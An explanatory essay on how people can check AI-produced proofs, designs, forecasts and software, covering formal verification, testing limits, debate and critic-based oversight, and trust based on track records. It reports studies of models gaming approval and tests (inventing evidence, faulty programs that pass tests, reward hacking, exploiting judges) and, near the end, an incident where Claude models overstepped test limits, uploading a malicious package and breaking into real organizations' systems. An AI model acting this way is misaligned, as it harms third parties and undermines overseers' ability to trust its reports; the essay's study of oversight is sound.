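Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple example. A student wants to prove that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The student factors it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the product is −1 but the original expression is 1. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². The Lean check showed that the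 theorem was true, but the student's proof was still wrong.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, the differences are more technical. One lemma limits the size of a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker. It needs *m* + 5 because the code sums a different infinite series. The paper and the code also give different bounds on an effect of the fluid's pressure, using substantially different arguments.

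OpenAI described its code as formalizations of "the results presented" in the paper. That is accurate if "results" means the main theorem, but not if it means every lemma. The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up, but a mathematician who wants to use the stronger lemma in other work would have to check the paper's proof of it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into code is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. The difficulty comes from resolving ambiguities in the prose. But this is a worst-case result. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes, although they had told it where to look.

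Some also questioned whether OpenAI had proved the right theorem. The official version of the problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, lets an external force act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof relies on a very contrived one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an external force, and that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could never show that it can. OpenAI had solved the official problem, but even a formal statement that matched that problem perfectly would not answer the question most experts cared about. Only people who understood the subject could see the difference. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November.

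### Whether a proof must be intelligible

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a formal check leaves out something essential, because a proof must be intelligible to people and mathematicians must be able to share its ideas. They think proof is special because people can, in principle, go through the argument themselves instead of taking anyone's word for the theorem. They acknowledge that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, but think mathematicians have developed good ways of finding them.

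The mathematician Benjamin Friedman expresses a similar worry in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers that belief basically an appeal to authority. He does not think he *knows* a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Hales, who led the formalization of the Kepler conjecture, instead cares most that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilization. Someone who uses a theorem to design something needs it to be true, and gains little from a beautiful proof that is wrong.

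If the aim is to avoid errors, recent evidence favors Hales. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that an expert had been reading Masullo's proof for months. About eight hours after it appeared, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Quanta Magazine describes an influential 1996 paper that claimed a certain mathematical object could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, because Alpöge has since found such an object.

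De Toffoli and Duede's requirement therefore seems too strict as a test of whether someone has proved a theorem. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians do have to trust the software, but they already rely on colleagues for results outside their own field, and colleagues make more mistakes than Lean does. They can now drop the assumption from the thousands of results that relied on the hypothesis, even though nobody can explain why it is true.

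Understanding the proof matters more to mathematicians who want to extend it. Alpöge's theorem covers the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, but the same question remains open for broader families. To extend the proof, mathematicians would want to know which steps depend on special features of the functions it covers. If they changed the definitions and ran Lean again, they would see where the proof failed, but not whether the obstacle was fundamental or only a result of how Claude wrote the code. Alpöge plans to write up the argument properly and expects mathematicians to simplify it greatly. Until someone does, people can use the theorem with confidence but will struggle to learn anything from its proof.

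## Testing designs, predictions and software without understanding them

People usually find out whether a new protein works or a weather forecast is right by testing them, because no kernel can check either one. A test can show that something works even if nobody knows why. How much testing can replace understanding depends on how easy the answer is to check.

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but an ordinary computer using any published method would need far longer than a lifetime to recover them from the product. The check works equally well whether the answer came from a brilliant method or a lucky guess.

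Factoring is unusually easy to test because the target is exact, the check takes almost no effort, and the result doesn't change (83 × 97 is always 8,051). Tests of designs and predictions also need a clear target, a measurement quick and cheap enough to repeat, and conditions like those in which people will use the result, but few have all three.

People may be able to check a single alleged mistake even when the whole answer is too long to check. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 50-page proof. A reader may be unable to confirm every page, but if a critic offers a counterexample to one step, the reader can check just that counterexample. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer nobody has refuted may still be wrong, and that errors in some fields, such as those that depend on subjective judgment, lack such clear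 evidence.

### Proteins that bind to a target

Many medicines work by binding to a particular protein in the body. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets, with specialized models helping to supply the sequences and choose candidates. The company Onava made and tested them. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

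A failure rate of almost 90% matters little here, because a laboratory can make many candidates and keep the ones that work. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of working, testing 20 would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But the real odds depend on the target. The Japanese site oaoage reports in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) that 18 of the 35 successes were for the target IL-17A and only one was for TrkA.

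OpenAI also reported scores that it calculated without making any proteins. On a benchmark called MotifBench, 43.7% of its best internal model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialized program. This check is cheaper than laboratory testing, but it relies on software to predict how a protein will fold, so a software error could make a bad design look good. The comparison looks different in laboratory tests. As 凤凰网 notes, RFdiffusion's original paper reported that 19% of its designs bound, though that experiment and OpenAI's used different sets of targets.

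The binding test showed that 35 new proteins attach to their intended targets, but not that they leave other proteins alone, remain stable, have a useful effect or are safe, all of which oaoage lists as later steps.

Those steps can go badly wrong. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that bound to a protein called CD28 on immune cells, as its designers intended. Within a day all six men were critically ill, although monkeys had tolerated doses 500 times as high. Researchers later found that certain immune cells carry CD28 in humans but not in those monkeys, so the drug could not have set off the same reaction in the animal tests.

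### Forecasts scored against the weather

Weather forecasts are much easier to test. Within days, people can compare a forecast with readings from thousands of weather stations, at almost no extra cost and without following the calculations behind it. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its AI model GraphCast had beaten the leading physics-based model on about 90% of 1,380 measures, such as wind and temperature at different heights and up to ten days ahead.

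Testers still have to choose a score, and squared error, a common choice, can favor the wrong forecast. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town with winds of 40 meters per second or to miss it and leave the air calm. A forecast of 20 will be off by 20 either way, so its squared error is always 400. A forecast of 40 has a squared error of 0 if the storm hits and 1,600 if it misses, or 800 on average. The forecast of 20 gets the better score, even though the wind will be either 0 or 40. Developers often train AI models to minimize squared error, which tends to make their forecasts smooth out extremes.

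Good average scores are also weak evidence of how a model will handle weather more extreme than anything in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained a model on past weather after removing every tropical cyclone of category 3 to 5. When they tested it on category 5 storms, it consistently underestimated their strength. It did better when they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, because it could apply what it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

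*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared real forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model was more accurate than GraphCast and the other AI models at nearly every lead time. The AI models tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

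These models were from around 2023, and newer ones may do better. But test data can't include a record-breaking event that hasn't happened yet. Sun and colleagues worked around this by hiding known extremes from the model to test how it might handle unknown ones. They could do this only because they already suspected that strong storms would be a problem.

### A circuit that worked on one chip

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, set out to evolve rather than design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He loaded 50 random circuits in turn onto a chip that software can rewire, and scored how well each told the tones apart. The software then bred new circuits from the best ones, with random changes, for several thousand generations.

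The final circuit worked almost perfectly and was very small, but Thompson could not fully explain it. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) reports that some parts had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he disabled them. They probably influenced the rest through subtle physical effects that engineers normally try to avoid. The circuit performed less well when he moved it to another part of the chip, and it worked reliably only within a temperature range of about 10°C.

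Thompson's test had shown that this circuit worked on one patch of silicon at roughly room temperature. Evolution had selected for whatever helped in those conditions, including quirks of the chip that Thompson had never meant to use. He later scored candidates on several chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and got circuits that worked in all of these conditions. He fixed the problem by testing more broadly, without explaining the circuit, though he needed to know enough electronics to choose what to vary.

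Engineers who can't understand a design are better off if they understand the physics behind it. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses AI to design radio chips with irregular metal patterns that no engineer would draw, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them. But the patterns obey well-known equations of electromagnetism, so engineers can calculate how a chip should behave at a frequency they haven't measured. The group reports that people still need to correct some faulty designs.

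### Proofs about software

A program may accept far more inputs than anyone could try. There are about 18 billion billion possible eight-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need nearly 600 years. A formal proof can cover all of them. Keles (2026) describes this as a logical difference in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, because a test can show that some input crashes the program, while a proof makes a claim about every input.

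In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Libraries are pieces of code that other programs reuse. Their developers had already written small test programs, called fuzz harnesses, which feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned 239 of these into theorems, each with the following content:

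For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled test program ends normally, with no memory-safety violation and no failed assertion.

A memory-safety violation is an error such as reading past the end of a block of data, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a condition that the developers expect always to hold. The theorem covers every operating-system response and memory arrangement included in the project's formal model of Linux. It applies to single-threaded programs on RISC-V chips, but most laptops and phones use other chips and run a different compiled version. Claude also found hundreds of bugs along the way. Where it had to fix a bug before completing the proof, the proof applies to the repaired library, so anyone still using the old version has no guarantee.

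A test that only checks for crashes can pass a useless program. For example, a compression tool that turned every file into an empty one would pass unless the test harness also decompressed the output and compared it with the original, as some harnesses do.

Lim, Tu and colleagues point out a less obvious gap. They wrote a small library that lets a program read a stream of data in pieces. Suppose the stream is 64 bytes long and a program requests 40 bytes, then 40 more. The library should return only the 24 that are left. But it compares the request with the length of the whole stream instead of what remains, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness for this library reads only once, so it never triggers the bug. A proof that the harness never crashes would be correct even though the library is unsafe for ordinary use.

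One proposal is to replace fuzz harnesses with harnesses that cover every permitted sequence of calls to a library. Its proponents have written such harnesses for 29 libraries and released them as challenges, because a proof would have to handle sequences of any length.

Google DeepMind's proofs about the messaging app Signal are closer to what users want. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents proved several security properties of Signal's code, including forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify these properties and describe how the chip behaves.

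Such descriptions can contain errors. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports using AI agents to prove a theorem about a small operating system called xv6, and finding 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the model of the RISC-V chip. The paper emphasizes that it proves one precise statement, not that xv6 is free of bugs. Keles wants everyone to be this careful and to say which properties were verified whenever they call software "formally verified".

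### Where testing runs out

Some outcomes take too long to appear for a test to catch them. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 doctors in Boston reported on eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them. A trial that ended when the babies were born could not have revealed this, however many women it included, because the cancers appeared about two decades later, and nobody had thought to look for cancer in the daughters.

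Other outcomes are too rare to test for. Showing with 95% confidence that something fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million uses without a failure, which may be possible for a web page but not for a dam.

In open-ended work, people often can't say beforehand what a good answer would look like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has tried to measure such work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring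 philosophical arguments.

METR's staff could judge the AI-designed tests only because they know what makes a test useful. In other cases running a test can replace that kind of understanding, but here the measurement was the staff's own judgment. Checking this way was also slower and more expensive than running code.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is that developers can automatically reward a model in training when its code passes a test or its answer to a math problem is right. They can't easily do this when success is vague or slow to appear, and Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks,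 but the gap could still be growing if models are improving faster at tasks that are easy to score.

If the gap persists, AI will be least reliable at the work that people find hardest to check. A manager can run the code an AI writes and see whether it works. If the AI recommends a product to build next, the manager may wait years to find out how it does, and will never see how the alternatives would have done.

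### What knowing the mechanism adds

Someone who knows why a thing works can predict how it will behave in conditions nobody has tested. If the developers of TGN1412 had known which of the monkeys' cells lacked CD28, they could have predicted that the animal tests would miss the main danger. Similarly, physics-based weather models have an advantage with record heat because the equations for moving air still apply at temperatures higher than any in the archive. Predictions based on understanding can be wrong, as the surgeons who trusted their theory of breast cancer found out, so they need testing too whenever possible.

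Understanding can even add something to a proof. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (Scardicchio and Sondhi, 2026) examines a difficult proof that heat does not flow normally along a chain of quantum particles, because some stretches of the chain act as bottlenecks. The proof guarantees only that these stretches occur with at least a very small probability, and only when a disturbance to the chain is weak enough.

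Scardicchio and Sondhi carried out the proof's main construction on a computer, step by step, for chains of up to 32 particles. For the weakest disturbances they tried, suitable stretches were one to ten million times as likely as the proof guaranteed. The construction failed less often with each step, as the argument requires. With stronger disturbances, the failure rate fell more slowly, which suggests that the mechanism stops working when disturbances are strong enough. They recommend similar calculations for AI-generated proofs, including those that software has already checked.

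## Using AI systems to check AI answers for a human judge

A manager who can't tell whether an AI's business advice is sound, and can't wait years to find out, could ask a second AI to criticize it. The manager then only has to judge the criticism, which may be much easier. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are.

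### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one method, debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right.

Suppose a charity's accounts list 1,024 payments, and the judge has time to compare only one of them with its receipt. System A gives a total of $500,000, and system B gives $500,900. The judge asks both for the totals of the first 512 payments and the last 512. A answers $240,000 and $260,000, while B answers $240,000 and $260,900. They agree on the first half, so the judge splits the second half in two and asks again. (If they disagreed on both halves, the judge could pursue either.) After ten rounds they disagree about a single payment, which A puts at $100 and B at $1,000. The receipt shows $1,000, so the judge rules for B.

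The judge never adds up the accounts, but has to understand that a total is the sum of its parts to see why the receipt helps settle the dispute. The receipt doesn't prove that B's total is correct, because both systems could have misread some other payment in the same way, and then they would never argue about it.

Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than the truth. That holds in this example, because a false total forces A to make another false statement in every round, until one of them concerns a receipt. In less clear-cut disputes, how easy a position is to defend may depend instead on whether the debater believes it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their beliefs. That helps the judge reach the correct answer when the model's beliefs are right, but presumably misleads the judge when they are wrong.

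The best-known objection concerns long arguments whose flaw is hard to locate. Suppose a dishonest system offers an argument with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and neither system can tell which. The honest system may have good grounds for rejecting the conclusion, but a step it challenges at random has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the wrong one. The judge can't distrust every argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because nobody can find a flaw in a sound argument either. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. This removes the need to find the flaw, but the mathematical guarantee holds only for arguments whose conclusions still hold when those estimates are slightly off.

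### Experiments with debate

Debates can help people who start with the wrong idea. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of them began with a false belief. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true, and their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

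A score of 57.6% is still not much better than a coin toss. Combining several people's judgments by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but the increase on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop may be due to chance. Both models already got most answers right without debate, so there were fewer mistakes for it to correct and more chances for it to mislead them.

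Other research suggests that oversight gets harder as the gap in ability widens. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in four games, and measured the gap with Elo ratings. A chess player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent can expect about one point from eleven games. At that gap, the overseers succeeded 51.7% of the time in debates, but 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% when looking for backdoors hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that success fell further in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. The games are much simpler than real supervision, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

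### Critics

A critic model checks an answer and outputs any objections to it. The judge has to understand the disputed step well enough to check the objection, but does not have to examine the rest of the answer.

Elasky and colleagues tested this with programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In one pairing, the strong model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, while the judge could solve only 12.5%. In three of five pairings, judges given a critic's response scored 7 to 16 points higher than judges given only the proposer's case, mainly because they endorsed fewer wrong solutions. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

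In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize its objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an organization could check for both problems before relying on a critic. It could also save money by stopping after a single critique, since that gave almost all of the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

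Earlier studies found that AI critics also help people find flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes report flaws that don't exist. A judge who believes a false alarm will reject a correct answer. As with human reviewers, this does more harm when the AI is already accurate.

### Training for approval and training for legibility

Developers commonly train a model by rewarding answers that people approve of, which can make its mistakes harder to catch. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people only 3 to 10 minutes to check models' answers to questions about long passages, or their solutions to programming problems. Training on approval did not make the models better at these tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty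 programs that passed the tests people ran.

Those were small models by today's standards, but the same problem has since appeared in debate. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training against a weaker AI judge made debaters more accurate at math but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another 2026 study found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Debate may therefore reduce the incentive to mislead, but it doesn't remove it.

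Developers can also train a model to write *legible* answers, which a weaker reader can check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school math. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then rewarded a larger "helpful" model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" version for wrong solutions that it accepted. They retrained the verifier on both kinds and repeated the cycle. People with limited time got better at checking the helpful model's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky model's. Legibility training therefore helps if the developer rewards correct solutions, but a solution that is easy to follow could have come from either kind of training.

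Reading a legible answer also takes more work than judging a debate, because the reader has to follow the whole argument, though in easier steps. The judge of the charity's accounts had to check only one receipt.

### Ranking models on questions people can't fully follow

Marro and colleagues compare AI models without a trustworthy answer key by having the models criticize one another's answers. Each of eight models wrote and answered one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. A question counted only if its author's answer survived criticism from every other model. The other models then tried the question, and its author looked for faults in their answers. The author could object that an answer contained a specific error or was too obscure to check. If the author raised no objection, or its objection failed, the answer counted as correct.

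The resulting ranking was close to the models' ranking on three established math competitions, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order.

AI judges ruled on each objection first, but people still had to settle those on which the judges were not unanimous. These people had a master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science. They could use AI tools and skip questions outside their competence, and their work took about 90 hours. They also had to judge whether an answer was too obscure, which depends on how much the reader knows.

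When Marro and colleagues replaced the people with AI models, the ranking barely changed, even with GPT-3.5, by far the weakest of the eight. Ruling on one alleged error seems to take much less ability than answering the question. But the people saw only disputes that had divided the AI judges, so they would not have seen a mistake that all the judges made.

### Judging research proposals

An AI that reviews research plans needs something closer to an expert's judgment, because no counterexample can show that a plan is a poor use of the next four months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models can judge such plans. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the test used 92 pairs in which a researcher had confidently rated one proposal much higher than the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal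 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Almost all the other models were indistinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two of them scored near chance, and Astra scored below it.

Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would score 77%. They got this figure by comparing each preference with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who stated that preference. But the pairs all had a clear favorite. On ordinary comparisons, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before any discussion. In 17% of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, and in 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize.

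Some of the models' failures had little to do with research judgment. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web.

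Training a model on experts' preferences can help it predict them. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that scientists agreed with one another about research ideas 61% of the time. Existing AI evaluators did little better than chance, but a model trained on biologists' preferences matched them on 62% to 69% of comparisons. Such a model might reproduce the biologists' prejudices, because its training rewarded agreement with them whether or not the ideas they preferred would have worked.

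Testing against results avoids this. *TasteVal* (2026) had models and human experts plan experiments with the same computing budget and the same AI to write the code, then measured the outcomes. The best model beat a baseline made up of the best human attempt at each task. Models may therefore have better research judgment than TASTE suggests, at least where an experiment can quickly show who was right. For proposals whose value takes years to appear, experts' opinions are still the main evidence, and judged against those opinions, today's models are poor substitutes for a human reviewer.

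### Shared blind spots

All these methods work less well when the checker makes the same mistakes as the author. Suppose an AI gets 10% of answers wrong and a checker catches 80% of the wrong ones. Then 2% of all answers will be wrong and go unnoticed. But if 60% of the author's errors come from false beliefs that the checker shares, and the checker misses all of those and catches 80% of the rest, 6.8% of answers will be wrong and go unnoticed. A second checker with the same beliefs would lower this only to about 6.2%, and adding more could not bring it below 6%.

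AI models share many errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong on one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. In the same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own.

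This makes agreement between strong models hard to interpret. In the math experiment, Marro and colleagues looked for pairs of answers to the same question that contradicted each other even though both had survived criticism. At least one answer in each such pair had to be wrong. These contradictions occurred in 4.2% of pairs overall, but in no more than 0.4% when both answers came from leading models. They take this as a sign that their method misses fewer errors as models improve. It probably does, but leading models that made the same mistake would not contradict each other either.

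A more diverse group of judges may help. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

An organization can also measure how many errors its checker shares with the author model. It can collect mistakes that the author model actually made and that people or tests later exposed, then count how many the checker misses. Invented errors are a poor substitute, because the checker may catch them easily and still miss the ones it would have made itself.

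## Trusting an AI adviser because it has been right before

People who can't check an AI's answers, even with the help of other AIs, can still ask how often it has been right. Some philosophers think a good enough record is sufficient reason to trust an answer, so someone who disagrees with a more reliable adviser should simply follow the adviser.

### Why an authority's word might replace one's own reasons

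The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of an investor deciding whether to sell some shares. All she knows about a financial expert is that the expert makes the right decision more often than she does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert is right 90% of the time and the investor 70%. If she always follows the expert, she will be wrong 10% of the time, but if she backs her own judgment in a quarter of their disagreements, she will be wrong 15% of the time. Raz concluded that she can match the expert's record only by letting the expert's judgment replace her own.

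Philosophers call this *preemption*. In a 2012 book, Linda Zagzebski extended it from actions to beliefs. She holds that when an authority is more likely than I am to reach the truth, its belief should replace my own reasons rather than add to them. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

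*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies the argument to AI before rejecting it. The case for preemption looks, if anything, stronger for AI than for human advisers, because in narrow fields an AI can be more accurate than any human expert, and it doesn't get tired or have a career to protect. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) objects that accurate predictions don't make an AI a genuine expert. That may be true, but Raz's argument requires only accuracy, and the investor would lose just as much by overruling an equally accurate AI.

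Keren raises a better objection in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. The investor has to either sell or keep her shares, but a person deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. If the investor believed only what she and the expert agreed on, she would hold a false belief in 3% of cases instead of 10%, though she would have no opinion in 34%. Similarly, a doctor who disagrees with an AI can often order another test before deciding. Preemption therefore makes most sense when someone must act now and can't find out more.

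The argument also assumes that the investor knows nothing else relevant. If she has just heard that the company's chief accountant is under arrest, and the expert hasn't, she has good reason not to defer.

### Reliability without insight

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends trust in computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes one good cup, the next will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck.

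Durán and Formanek call their version *computational reliabilism*. It gives scientists four kinds of grounds for trusting a simulation:

- They can verify that the program correctly solves its equations, and validate its results against measurements.
- They can see whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- They can look at how often the techniques behind it have succeeded or failed.
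- They can rely on experts' knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself.

Scientists also need reasons to think these checks are reliable. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

Durán has since extended the view to algorithms in general, and in medicine it supports much the same conclusion as London's argument. But there are fewer grounds for trusting a neural network than a traditional simulation. A neural network learns from data, so it has no underlying equations for its code to solve correctly, and experts can say less about its assumptions. Trust in it therefore depends much more on validation and past success, which together make up its track record.

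### Chess engines

This kind of trust has worked most clearly with chess engines. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Deep Fritz beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006. For a while, teams of people and engines could beat engines playing alone, but people contributed less as engines improved. Grandmasters now routinely accept an engine's evaluation of a move before they understand the reason for it.

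It is reasonable to trust a chess engine because it has been right before. The rules are fixed, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and the result arrives within hours. Engines have played many millions of games. The board shows everything that matters about a position, so a player rarely has relevant information that the engine lacks. For positions with seven pieces or fewer, databases give the correct result with best play, so anyone can check the engine's answer exactly.

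Even a player who trusts an engine because of its record needs to know what its ratings measure. The engine rates a move as if equally strong moves will follow. A person who plays a highly rated move may then have to find another ten difficult ones, and might do better with a simpler move that the engine rates lower.

### What a perfect record can show

Suppose an adviser has been right in all *n* of its past cases. If its true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. By the usual 95% standard, the highest error rate compatible with the record is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05. When *n* is large, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

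A thousand successes without a failure are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 0.3%, and a single failure in 1,000 cases raises that limit to about 0.47%. The rule of three also implies that ruling out a one-in-a-million disaster takes about three million successes without a failure. Parasnath Tiwari, the farmer who decided to trust the monsoon forecasts after one good season, had a record of one success. The rule doesn't work for such a short record, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the error rate.

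The true error rate may be far below the limit, but the limit matters when one failure loses much more than one success gains. Say an AI has recommended 1,000 trades, each of which earned $1,000, and a bad trade would lose $1 million. At an error rate of 0.3%, which 1,000 successes don't rule out, the average trade loses about $2,000.

This calculation also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, that somebody learns how each case turned out, that errors are independent, and that the adviser behaves the same way when the stakes are high. Any of these assumptions can be false for a real adviser.

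### New cases that differ from the old ones

In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that normally plays better than any professional. Researchers had used another program to search for weaknesses and found that the Go program often failed to detect an opponent slowly encircling a large group of its stones. An ordinary human player would probably have seen the danger. The program's record came from games against opponents who didn't try this.

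In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

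Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation for the model's behavior. It then reran parts of the incident with altered evidence and found that making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task, and that relying on the model's own account of its beliefs was a mistake. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack.

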